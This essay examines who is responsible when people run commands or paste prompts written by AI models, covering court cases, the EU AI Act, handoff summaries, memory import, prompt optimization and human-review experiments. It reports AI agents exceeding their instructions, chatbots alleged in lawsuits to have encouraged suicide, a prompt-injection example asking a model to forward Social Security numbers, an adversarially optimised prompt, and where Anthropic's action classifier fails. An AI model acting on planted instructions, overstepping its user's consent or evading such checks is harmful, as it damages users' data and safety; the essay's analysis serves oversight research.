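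Tom suspected nothing, so ordinary carelessness describes him better than wilful blindness, the criminal law doctrine that treats people as knowing the truth if they suspect it and deliberately avoid confirming it. A careless person can be liable for a loss without relieving whoever supplied the faulty instruction of responsibility, so Tom could owe his sister an apology, and perhaps damages.

One could argue that Tom made an informed decision earlier, when he began running whatever the chatbot gave him. He knew in a general way that this was risky, so it seems fair to hold him accountable for the habit. But he made that one decision before the command that deleted the folder existed.

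### When the instruction comes from a model

In both *Kennedy* and *Michael*, the person who supplied the means could stand trial for it, but a model cannot. If the photograph owner was only an instrument, nobody corresponds to the mother in *Michael*, because no court can convict a model or order it to pay for the pictures. The condition about acting in concert raises the same problem. A partner must be able to carry a share of the responsibility, which a chatbot can't do, even if it and the user look very much like partners when they work through a plan.

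The model's maker can at least be sued. But it doesn't fit the mother's role either, since it didn't intend the deletion and had probably never heard of the folder. A closer match would be a pharmacy that mislabeled a bottle. A claim against it would rest on negligence or product liability law, neither of which requires an intention to harm. In some cases nobody is to blame, because the user was reasonably ignorant and the maker reasonably careful. Hart and Honoré's rule helps a court choose between two people, so it is of little help when only one of the parties is a person.

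In several American lawsuits, the AI's maker is now in the supplier's position. The simplest involves no relaying. Robby Starbuck, a conservative commentator, alleges that Google's AI products showed users false claims that he had committed serious crimes. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026) reports that a Delaware judge refused in July 2026 to dismiss the case, finding that he had alleged enough to show that the statements reached third parties. At this stage Delaware requires only that the alleged facts be conceivable, so the ruling doesn't establish that they are true. In a defamation case, the harm is done once someone reads the statement. The reader doesn't have to act on it, so there is no later act that could break the chain of causation.

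The user's own act matters much more in the suits over suicides. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in California in August 2025 after the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his death. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied causing his death and argued that, to the extent anything could be called a cause, the harm resulted at least partly from Adam's own misuse and unauthorised use of ChatGPT. This resembles the argument that succeeded in *Kennedy*, though the law is different. A court that followed the Lords' reasoning would also have to consider their exceptions for the young and the vulnerable.

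In an earlier suit, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs a service for talking to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed and treated the app as a product for the claims about its design. The ruling did not decide whether the boy's own act broke the chain of causation, and no jury decided it either, because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

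A lawsuit that Joel Gavalas filed against Google in March 2026 involves something closer to relaying. He alleges that Google's chatbot, Gemini, drew his adult son Jonathan into a delusion and gave him real-world "missions". According to the complaint, Jonathan went on one of these to a storage site near Miami's airport to intercept a truck carrying a humanoid robot, but no truck came. Jonathan later killed himself. Google said publicly that Gemini had told him it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis line many times.

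If the allegations are true, Jonathan Gavalas understood each thing he did in the narrow sense that he knew where he was driving, but he was wrong about the reason for going. His mistake concerned facts about the world, such as whether there was a truck, while the mistake in *Field* concerned another person's intention, so *Field* does not necessarily make his mistake irrelevant. The Lords' exception for mistake would be the natural place to start.

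His case also raises the question of how freely a person acts after long exposure to one voice. English courts haven't settled this even where the voice is human. In *Field*, the Court of Appeal noted that homicide charges had recently come before trial courts over suicides that followed long periods of domestic abuse, and gave this as one reason for sending the case to the Supreme Court.

### Answerable, but not a check

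A court can hold Tom responsible for the deleted folder without finding that his involvement gave any protection against the deletion. The safety claim depends on that protection, and the philosophical literature on "meaningful human control" offers a way to distinguish it from responsibility.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), a paper mainly about weapons and self-driving cars, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for such control. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. Under the tracing condition, it must be possible to trace what the system does to at least one person involved in its design or operation who can understand the system's capabilities and appreciates that others may rightly hold them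 responsible for its effects.

Ruth meets the tracing condition. She also contributes to tracking, because she would have noticed and stopped if the command had conflicted with something she cared about. The photograph owner probably doesn't meet the tracing condition, because she can't foresee what `rm -r` will do, so we have to look for a responsible person at the company that built the chatbot.

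Tom meets the tracing condition because he can understand the system and knows that his sister will be entitled to blame him. But he does nothing to help meet the tracking condition. His reasons for wanting to keep her pictures had no influence on what happened, because nothing in the command could have made him stop. A person can therefore be fully answerable for an act without being a check on it.

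The photograph owner faces a different danger, that people will blame her anyway. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares some human operators to a car's crumple zone, which is built to collapse in a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the person nearest to a failure takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes, although ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot had disconnected, and the crew had to fly by hand in confusing conditions for which automation had given them little practice.

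A relaying user can easily become a crumple zone. Her laptop's command history lists `rm -r /Volumes/Family/Photos` under her username, with no record of the chatbot. The terms of service may also require her to check the output before relying on it. Both make it easy to show that the act was hers, but they don't help her understand the command. Makers also have less reason to make the commands easier to understand if they can point to her decision whenever something goes wrong.

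There is still reason to hold relayers responsible. If Tom expects to answer for what he runs, he may start reading it, and then he would be a check on it. The photograph owner could respond to blame only by asking more questions or giving up on commands.

### What European law asks of an overseer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is an attempt to require human checking. Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or border control, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for anomalies, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system gives people information or recommendations for their decisions.

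Tom would perhaps gain only a little from these provisions, because he can already understand the command and decline it. He may even know about automation bias but think it affects only other people. The article requires conditions that make good oversight possible, but a person can work under those conditions for months without reading anything. Its rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely, using their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This doesn't guarantee careful reading, but the check no longer depends on one person's attention.

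The Act separately requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The photograph owner lacks the competence, and the office worker lacks the authority because her manager has told her to enter whatever the planning software recommends.

None of this is in force yet for high-risk systems. The duties were due to start in August 2026 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, and in August 2027 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices. *The National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that amendments had moved the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. Even then, Article 14 will not apply to someone who asks a general chatbot for help with her own photographs.

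## How a prompt written by a model works in a later session

Tom ran his command seconds after the chatbot wrote it. A model's text can also take effect days later, if someone copies it into a new session. Chatting with a model doesn't change the model itself, so the first session can affect the second only through text.

In the notation of the equivalence argument, let *h* be the whole text of the first session and *M* the model. The user asks for a summary and receives *s* = *M*(*h* + her request). She then starts a second session with *s* and a new message of her own. The model no longer has access to *h*, so anything the summary left out can reach the model only if she remembers it and types it in. Any mistakes in *s* look the same as the correct parts.

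People call a summary written for this purpose a handoff summary. Suppose the photograph owner has got her sorting program to run, but her chat has become so long that she wants to continue in a new one. The model might write:

> The goal is to sort the photographs by year. Pillow is installed, and the first run worked. The user likes short answers and doesn't want questions about individual files. The next step is to delete the duplicates.

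The prompt carries a goal, a style, a rule and a plan into the new session. The user stated the goal herself, but the rule about questions might come from one evening when she typed "yes, fine, just do it", and she may never have mentioned duplicates. She could have checked each line against her own messages in the old chat, but the new chat contains only the model's account of them.

### Summaries that nobody pastes

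Software can write and reload these summaries without the user's help, as the Claude app does when a chat grows too long. Programmers call this compaction, and it can happen several times in a long agent loop while the user is away.

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), its published rules for how its models should behave, describes a different method. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, the software cuts parts of it, prioritizing keeping the newest and most relevant ones. The user may not know that this has happened or which parts the model can still see. A summary can also reword the user's instructions, while cutting can only remove them.

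Losses also accumulate over repeated summaries. If each summary has a 95% chance of keeping an instruction, the instruction has only about a 60% chance of remaining after ten. Later summaries can't restore a lost instruction, because the model no longer receives the message that contained it. An invented instruction can persist, however, since each new summary may copy it from the last.

A user who pastes a handoff summary into a new session by hand can read it first, delete any line she doesn't want, and choose when to use it. With automatic compaction, the software triggers the summary, the model writes it, and the user may never read it.

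### Moving a memory from ChatGPT to Claude

Many chatbots also keep a "memory", stored notes about the user that the software can supply to new sessions. In March 2026 Anthropic began promoting a way to import these notes from a competitor. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new prompt forces ChatGPT to reveal everything it knows about you* described it at launch as a feature for paying customers. MacRumors' *Anthropic Adds Free Memory Feature and Import Tool to Lure ChatGPT Users* (2026) reported that free users had access from 2 March.

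No direct connection between the two companies is involved. As the programmer Willison (2026) remarked, the feature "is a prompt", and the user carries the text between the chatbots. The steps, according to Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude*, are these:

1. The user selects "Start import" in Claude's settings and copies a prompt that Anthropic has written.
2. She pastes the prompt into a chat with her old chatbot, say ChatGPT, and sends it. It begins "I'm moving to another service and need to export my data."
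3. ChatGPT prints what it has stored about her, including her instructions about tone and format, personal details, projects and preferences. She copies the list.
4. She pastes the list into a text box in Claude's settings and clicks "Add to memory".
5. Claude extracts what it treats as the key information and stores it as separate entries.
6. If she likes, she clicks a button that starts a new conversation with another ready-made message, "I updated my memory. What did you learn about me?"

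She can read and edit the text at several points. Anthropic suggests changing the prompt in step 1 to leave out sensitive information. The best time to edit is between steps 3 and 4, when the whole list is on her screen and she can delete anything false before Claude receives it. Anthropic doesn't describe any approval step between steps 4 and 5. She can review the entries only after Claude has stored them, then correct them in the settings or by asking Claude in a chat.

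When a user moves ChatGPT's stored notes about her to Claude, she sends every message but may not have written any of them. Anthropic wrote the request to ChatGPT in her voice ("Instructions I've given you"), ChatGPT wrote the reply, and Claude decided which parts to keep. Much of the reply may also be ChatGPT's earlier wording, since a chatbot's stored notes often paraphrase what a user said.

In its prompt, Anthropic tries to limit further rewording by asking the old chatbot to preserve the user's words where possible and not to "summarize, group, or omit any entries". But the extraction in step 5 allows Claude to do some of the condensing that the prompt forbade. Anthropic also warns that Claude may drop personal details unrelated to work and may not always import memories successfully.

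The Decoder adds that the transfer misses Custom Instructions (standing instructions that a ChatGPT user writes) and that chatbot memories generally contain gaps and errors. The import can therefore omit rules the user wrote and include ones ChatGPT inferred. If ChatGPT inferred from one hurried afternoon that she always wants short answers, Claude may now give her short answers too. She could fix this in a minute by reading the list, but she has little reason to read it when the tool advertises an easy move.

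### How pasted text gains authority

Pasting can also change how strictly a model should follow text. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by where they come from. Fixed rules that nobody can override come first, followed by messages from OpenAI, developers who build on its models, and users, in that order. Below these are default guidelines, which can be overridden by context alone. The assistant's messages, the output of programs it calls, and quoted text have no authority by default. A model should treat any instructions in them as information unless someone with authority has told it to follow them.

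Suppose the photograph owner starts her new session in a coding agent that runs on an OpenAI model and can delete files. The line "Next step: delete the duplicates" could reach the model in several ways:

| How the line reaches the model | Its authority by default |
|---|---|
| The model wrote it earlier in the same session | None |
| She pastes it in quotation marks and asks what it means | None |
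| She pastes it in quotation marks and types "follow this plan" | A user's instruction, because she has delegated her authority to it |
| She pastes it as plain text | A user's instruction, unless the model works out that it is pasted material |

The wording is the same each time, but in the last case it has become the user's own request, even though she may not have read it.

The rule about questions could do more damage than the plan. Under the Model Spec, the user and the assistant agree in advance on when the assistant must stop for approval. If the model in the old session wrongly inferred that she wanted no questions, the prompt she pastes could keep the model in the new session from checking with her, and the instruction would appear to come from her.

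The order of messages matters too, because a later user message overrides an earlier one that conflicts with it. If she types "keep every file" and then pastes the summary in a second message, the pasted line overrides what she typed, but her typed instruction would override the pasted line if she pasted the summary first.

OpenAI foresaw careless pasting and wants a model to infer where pasted material begins and ends, then treat it as if it were in quotation marks. If the origin of an instruction is unclear, the model should ask before doing anything that could do harm. In OpenAI's example, a user pastes an article on productivity and asks for an email summarising it. The article ends with a request to search her email for "SSN", the usual abbreviation for a Social Security number, and forward any matches to a stranger. The model should draft the summary and ask whether she meant for it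 to follow that request.

That request is easy to spot because it has nothing to do with productivity. "Delete the duplicates" fits the photograph owner's task, and a summary written on her behalf sounds like something she might have written. I expect the protection to be much weaker here, since little about the instruction looks suspicious. A rule that applies no matter who wrote the instruction helps more. Deleting files is hard to undo, so the model should prefer a reversible step, such as moving the duplicates to a folder.

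The user can also supply the missing information herself, roughly as the blogger did when he put a note above his pasted summary saying that the assistant had generated it. Under OpenAI's rules, a summary would not count as the user's own instructions if she put it in quotation marks and added a sentence saying where it came from.

These rules come from the 27 October 2025 version of the Model Spec. OpenAI has revised it several times since, so the exact wording may have changed. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list August 2026 changes to the guidance on teenagers and false premises, among other things, but don't mention the levels of authority. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* records another revision on 29 October 2026. Anthropic sets its own rules for Claude.

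Models also don't always behave as published rules describe. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as partly a target, usually written for zero to three months ahead, and acknowledges that OpenAI's models don't yet fully meet it. OpenAI tests compliance with short conversations that another model grades against a rubric. These tests may reveal little about how a model handles a handoff summary several pages long that contains one mistaken instruction among many correct ones.

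### Prompts that models write for a score

Nobody grades most handoff summaries, but researchers have run many experiments in which models write prompts and software keeps the ones that work best. In 2022, Zhou and colleagues introduced a method called Automatic Prompt Engineer. They showed a model examples of inputs and correct outputs and collected many guesses at the instruction that would produce those outputs. They then tested each guess on further examples and kept the highest scorer. On most of their 24 language tasks, the winning instruction did at least as well as one written by a person.

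In 2023 Yang and colleagues at Google DeepMind added a memory of earlier attempts. Their method, OPRO, works in a loop:

1. Give a model a list of earlier prompts with their scores, along with some example problems.
2. Ask it for new prompts that might score higher.
3. Test these on a set of training problems.
4. Add the best to the list and repeat.

One model-written prompt for school mathematics problems was "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." Google's PaLM 2-L model answered 80.2% of the test problems correctly with this prompt, compared with 71.8% with "Let's think step by step", a well-known prompt written by people.

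A score alone doesn't reveal why a prompt failed. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, therefore gave the model that writes the prompts a record of each attempt as well, including the reasoning and any error messages. Their method works on systems that may use several prompts, each for a different part of a job:

1. Start with a simple prompt for each part. Divide the training problems into one set for learning and another for comparing candidates.
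2. Choose a candidate to improve. GEPA discards candidates that another one beats or equals across the board, then picks at random among the rest, favouring those that come top on more problems.
3. Run the candidate on a few learning problems and collect its scores, the record of what it did, and written feedback.
4. Show all this to a model and ask it to rewrite one of the prompts.
5. Run the new version on the same problems. If its score has improved, keep it and test it on the comparison set.
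6. Repeat until the budget runs out, then return the candidate with the best average.

The random choice in step 2 keeps the search from getting stuck on one early success. The written feedback in step 3 is much like the error message that the photograph owner pasted, except that software supplies it.

Agrawal and colleagues tried GEPA on six sets of problems, including mathematics, following precise instructions, and answering questions from several documents. They compared it with MIPROv2, an earlier system that adjusts both instructions and worked examples. On the smaller model, Qwen3 8B, they also compared it with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that changes the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) and leaves the prompt alone. The average scores, out of 100, were:

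| Method | Qwen3 8B | GPT-4.1 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Simple starting prompts | 45.2 | 53.0 |
| MIPROv2 | 47.8 | 58.7 |
| GRPO | 48.9 | Not tested |
| GEPA | 54.9 | 65.2 |
| GEPA, also merging prompts from different candidates | 52.4 | 66.4 |

GRPO used 24,000 scored attempts for each set of problems, while GEPA used about 3,900 on average. GEPA raised GPT-4.1 Mini's score from 38 to 69 on questions that require several documents, but only from 47.8 to 52.7 on following precise instructions. On competition mathematics with the smaller model, GRPO scored 38 and GEPA scored 32.

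The largest gains look more impressive than they are because the baseline prompts were weak. One starting prompt read, in full, "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." GEPA turned it into a page of advice on searching for what the first document had left out, with an example of looking up a whole region when that document covered only one parish. Anyone who knew the task could have improved on the original line. The evidence that models can outdo human prompt writers comes from the 2022 and 2023 experiments, and even there the human prompts were not the best an expert could write given days to work on them.

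The most useful result for relaying is that the prompts still worked after a change of model. Unchanged prompts that GEPA had developed with Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average from 53.0 to 62.0. In an early experiment with code for AMD chips, an agent using GPT-4o reached only 4.25% on a measure of how fully the code used the chip, even with ten attempts at each program. A single prompt from GEPA raised that to 26.85%. That page of text passed lessons from one long series of attempts to another, as a good handoff summary should. But GEPA had tested it against many others, which no one had done with the photograph owner's first-draft summary.

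None of this shows a model using prompts to pursue its own goals. People chose the problems and the scoring, and software discarded whatever scored badly. Agrawal and colleagues reversed the score so that GEPA looked for a prompt that made a model do worse without contradicting the task. It found one that cut GPT-5 Mini's success on 30 competition problems from 76% to 10%. The same procedure helped or harmed performance depending on what the researchers rewarded. Evidence of a model's own goals would have to be different, such as prompts that kept steering later sessions towards something nobody had rewarded, and that changed tactics when the old ones stopped working.

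The harmful prompt nevertheless suggests that reading a prompt before pasting it is not a reliable check. It specified an answer format and included unrelated statements that honey never spoils, that the Nile is the longest river, and that dolphins sleep with one eye open. With these additions, GPT-5 Mini ended most replies by copying the placeholder for the answer instead of filling it in. A careful reader might have thought the prompt odd, but I doubt she would have predicted this effect.

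### Text that passes from model to model

If users keep asking for a new summary of the last summary, small changes can build up. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, studied this using a design from research on human culture, in which each person in a chain passes a story to the next. They replaced the people with models. The first model received a text written by a person and an instruction to rephrase it, take inspiration from it or continue it. Each later model received the same instruction and the previous model's text:

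text*ᵢ*₊₁ = LLM(task, text*ᵢ*).

The study ran five chains of 50 steps each for every combination of 20 starting texts, three instructions and six models, the newest of which was GPT-4o-mini. At each step, it measured the text's length, how toxic it was (meaning rude or disrespectful), how positive it was, and how hard it was to read.

Toxicity fell almost to zero within a few steps. The other properties depended more on the instruction and the model. The spread of positive and negative texts changed little when the models only rephrased, but more with looser instructions. Texts tended to get shorter with GPT-3.5 and longer with GPT-4o-mini. The effects of many steps were often hard to predict from a single step. In one comparison, Mistral-7B's text was less toxic than Llama3-8B's at the first step, but much more toxic after nine steps.

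To measure convergence, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line relating each property at the end of a chain to its value at the start:

final value = *I* + *s* × initial value.

If *s* is between 0 and 1, repeatedly feeding the output of one chain into another would move the property toward *I* / (1 − *s*), whatever its starting value. They call that value an attractor and use 1 − *s* to measure its strength. For example, suppose the line for length were 300 + 0.4 × initial length. A 1,000-character text would be 700 characters long after the first chain, 580 after the second and 532 after the third, approaching 500. A 100-character text would approach 500 from below.

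Every combination they tested had an attractor in this sense. Attraction was strongest when the models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it, so it matters a good deal how much freedom a model has. A request to "improve this prompt", repeated across sessions, leaves much more room for drift than a request to copy a list of memories word for word.

The experiment can't show whether a user's goals would drift as well. A brief could keep its length and tone while its instruction changed from "sort my photographs" to "tidy my photographs" and then to "delete the ones that look alike". A chain of handoff summaries would also differ from the chains in the experiment, because each session adds new work and messages from a real person.

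Nobody edited the text between steps, so the effect of a human editor is untested, but a small, regular correction could make a large difference. In the earlier example, a 1,000-character text shrinks to 700 over 50 steps and continues towards 500. If the pull is the same at every step, and an editor moved the length 2% of the way back towards 1,000 after each one, the text would settle at about 765 characters. A user who corrected each brief a little would have a lasting effect on it, provided that she compared each version with what she originally wanted. If she compared it only with the previous version, each change might look too small to correct.

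The photograph owner could also save her first request in a file and paste it unchanged at the top of every new session, so that her most important instructions always reached the model in her own words. The model would still receive the line about deleting duplicates, but it could compare that line with what she originally wrote.

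## Experiments with people who approve or carry out a model's instructions

The photograph owner can compare a pasted line with her original request only if she reads the line. Many coding agents also depend on their users to read what they approve. Until August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code by default asked for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. A busy programmer may see dozens or hundreds of these requests in a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for the decline in attention that follows.

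That August, Anthropic announced that software would by default review most Claude Code actions in place of the user on its individual and team plans. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change with an experiment on how well people review actions.

### One dangerous command

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

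The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode, in which a classifier model reads each proposed action and either allows or blocks it, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts, while the classifier's block rate stayed flat.

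Anthropic adds that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed. The remaining figures follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command had needed approval from both a tester and the classifier, 943 commands would have been stopped, only six more than the classifier stopped by itself. If the testers had spotted the 116 commands that the classifier missed at the same rate as the rest, they would have caught about 17 of them. Perhaps those commands looked less alarming than the rest, but six cases are too few to be sure.

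The testers were probably less careful than they would be at home, because the code wasn't theirs and none of their own photographs were at risk. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which tends to make people more careful, and it is hard to say which effect was larger.

Each tester saw only one planted command, so the 13.6% catch rate doesn't show how much individuals differ. Everyone could catch about one dangerous command in seven, or one person in seven could read every prompt and catch them all while the others catch none. A company that wanted human reviewers would hire differently in the two cases. The decline over a session also compares different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

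The classifier's score also needs careful interpretation. Anthropic did not report how often the classifier or the testers refused harmless commands in this study, and a program that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. In an earlier test, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' sessions, so it does not simply block everything. But planted commands may be unusually easy for it to catch, because it checks whether the user authorised an action, and a command inserted from outside the session is unrelated to the user's request.

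The earlier test included a harder set of cases, 52 real actions collected by Anthropic in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions while trying to help. The classifier missed 17% of them. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" some work has not clearly agreed to let it overwrite a project's shared history. The earlier post says that the classifier is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" where the stakes are high, and the August announcement still recommends that people review such changes themselves.

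Anthropic was also promoting its own product. Its announcement reports that business customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, which gives the company a reason to want fewer prompts. A repeat of the study by an outside group, using people's own code, would be better evidence. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so wide that these problems seem unlikely to reverse it. The comparison is with people who click through prompts as usual, and Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of prompts.

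### Consent in a pasted prompt

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so a persuasive excuse can't affect the decision. This works well as long as the user's messages come from the user.

Anthropic dealt with one exception, which arises when a coding agent hands part of a job to a second agent. The second agent's session shows the first agent's instruction as a user message, so everything in the instruction looks authorised. The classifier therefore checks the instruction at handover, when it is still recognisable as a model's choice.

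Pasting a handoff summary by hand creates the same situation without that check. If the photograph owner starts a new session with a summary that includes "delete the duplicates", the classifier would presumably treat the line as her permission. She might catch the mistake when she pastes the summary, but if she doesn't read it then, a later check for her consent will count that line as consent.

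### A hundred approvals

A small chance of missing a dangerous command matters more when there are many commands. Let *r* be the share of commands that are dangerous, *m* the share of dangerous commands that the reviewer misses, and *n* the number of commands. If each command is independent of the others, the chance that at least one dangerous command gets through is

1 − (1 − *r* × *m*)*ⁿ*.

Suppose that one command in 100 is dangerous. This rate is invented, and the true rate in ordinary work is probably much lower. Over 100 commands, the formula gives:

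| Reviewer | Dangerous commands caught | Chance that at least one gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 63% |
| A person at the testers' average rate | 13.6% | 58% |
| The classifier, at its rate on the 52 real cases | 83% | 16% |
| The classifier, at its rate in the August study | 89% | 10% |

Answering 100 approval prompts lowers a user's risk only from 63% to 58%. If she catches 17% of dangerous commands in the first half of the session and 5% in the second, the risk is 59%. If one user in seven catches every dangerous command and the others catch none, the average risk across all users is about 55%, but it is zero for the careful users and still 63% for everyone else.

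The classifier's advantage shrinks as the number of commands grows. The chance that it has let through at least one command it should have blocked also reaches 58% after about 790 commands, and 67% after 1,000. Anthropic recommends auto mode partly because it lets Claude work for hours without interruption, so some users will run many more commands, each with a lower risk.

Real commands are not independent. Dangerous ones may come in clusters, for instance when a model misunderstands a task and keeps acting on the same mistake. Fewer sessions would then contain dangerous commands, but the reviewer would face several in each of those sessions. A model may also try a similar command after one is blocked. Auto mode allows for this by returning to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, so the person at least reviews commands when there is a particular reason to look.

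### Following a chatbot's wrong answers

Pressing "approve" takes less effort than relaying a command by hand, and the testers had no conversation in which a model gave arguments for running a command. Experiments with chatbots come closer to that situation, but they usually involve answers to questions instead of commands, partly so that the experimenters know which answers are right.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from using a calculator, where a person deliberately hands over one task and keeps thinking about the rest. Their three experiments used seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a typical question of this kind, a notebook and a pencil cost $1.10 together, and the notebook costs a dollar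 more than the pencil. The pencil costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10.

In the first experiment, 359 people answered the questions in a university laboratory. Shaw and Nave let 238 of them consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, if they wished. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, chosen at random. It gave a short explanation each time.

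Participants consulted the chatbot on just over half the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People without a chatbot answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. Those who had one scored 71.0% when its answers were right and 31.5% when its answers were wrong. People with the chatbot also rated their confidence higher, at 77% on average against 65.3% for people working alone, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

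The 79.8% figure overstates how often people obeyed the chatbot. Shaw and Nave had chosen wrong answers that people tend to give anyway, so some of those who followed the chatbot would have made the same mistake without it. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm, but it includes people who never opened the chat. If the chatbot affected only those who consulted it, its wrong answers lowered their chance of being right by about 27 percentage points (14.3 divided by 0.528, the share of those questions on which participants consulted it), which is still a large effect.

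In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds for each question. They got fewer questions right than the others, but they consulted the chatbot about as often and followed its wrong answers at nearly the same rate, 72.3% against 74.6%. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, a correct answer from it more than made up for the lack of time. Under time pressure, these people scored 71.3% when the chatbot was right and 12.1% when it was wrong.

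In the third experiment, 238 of the 450 people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each question whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed slightly more of its correct answers, so they had become more selective, not just more suspicious. They still followed most of the wrong answers they asked for.

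Across the three experiments combined, people who said they trusted AI were more likely to follow its mistakes, while those who did well on a short intelligence test were less likely to. Overall, when people consulted a chatbot that was wrong, they adopted its answer 73.2% of the time, replaced it with the correct one 19.7% of the time, and replaced it with another wrong one 7.1% of the time. Similarly, a user who rejects a model's bad command can still type a different bad one.

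*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* is a preprint, and its questions are short puzzles with one right answer that a patient person could work out. The photograph owner can't work out what Pillow is by thinking harder, but she can look it up, which Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to do. As Shaw and Nave acknowledge, the experiments also cover only a single encounter with the chatbot, and people who use one every day may learn when to doubt it.

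### Admitting ignorance

The main difficulty in interpreting all of these results is that following advice is usually sensible if the adviser is usually right. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) raise this directly in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. They also point out that Shaw and Nave recorded whether people were right or wrong but gave them no way to decline to answer, which is sometimes the right choice for a person who can't tell whether an answer is correct.

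In five experiments with 3,132 participants in all, Marcoccia and colleagues asked six hard questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They picked details that people rarely write about, so that the language model they used was nearly always wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the time, and those who could consult the model declined 6% of the time. The second experiment replaced the live model with wrong answers prepared in advance, and the figures were 44% and 3%.

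One later experiment also measured confidence. People rated theirs at about 30 out of 100 without AI and about 76 with it, but they answered 28% of the questions correctly without AI and 10% with it. Offering ten cents for a right answer and taking away ten cents for a wrong one raised accuracy with AI to 17%, apparently because people asked for its advice less often, but they still declined only 2% of the time.

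The researchers suspected that people had forgotten about the money, so in the next experiment they mentioned it before every question. People with AI now declined 8% of the time, up from 2%, while those without it declined 41% of the time, up from 32%. Showing the advice without waiting for anyone to ask made little difference.

Declining to answer is more relevant to the safety claim than getting a puzzle right. The photograph owner has to notice that she doesn't understand the model's command, and stop. She rarely has to find a better one. Marcoccia and colleagues found that people declined to answer much less often when a ready-made answer was available. However, the participants had little reason to think the AI would be bad at questions about films, and a wrong guess cost them ten cents at most. Someone who could lose the only copy of her family photographs might hesitate longer.

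### What feedback does

Shaw and Nave's third experiment combined money and feedback, so the results can't show which made people more selective. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) varied feedback by itself. Participants first answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability. They then discussed five of them with a chatbot, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. In some conditions the chatbot argued for the correct answer in each of the first four conversations, and in others it always argued for the wrong one. The fifth conversation measured how much influence the chatbot still had.

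When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable chatbot persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without feedback, the reliable chatbot persuaded them 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%. Participants without feedback who had just received four wrong answers in a row trusted the chatbot as much as those who had received four right ones, because they hadn't been told whether the answers were correct.

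Reliance started high and fell when people saw mistakes, instead of starting low and growing with each success. These results suggest that Tom, who ran the command that deleted his sister's photographs, might have stopped reading the commands even if he hadn't first run twenty harmless ones. Jones and colleagues also found that participants trusted the chatbot more than they trusted people who gave advice in the same way (83% against 65%), and that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success.

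A user who relays a model's commands gets some feedback, since each command either runs or prints an error. That should help her learn whether the model is good at getting programs to run. She learns much less about mistakes the program doesn't report, such as moving photographs to the wrong folder. A silent failure looks like another success and gives her more reason to trust the next command.

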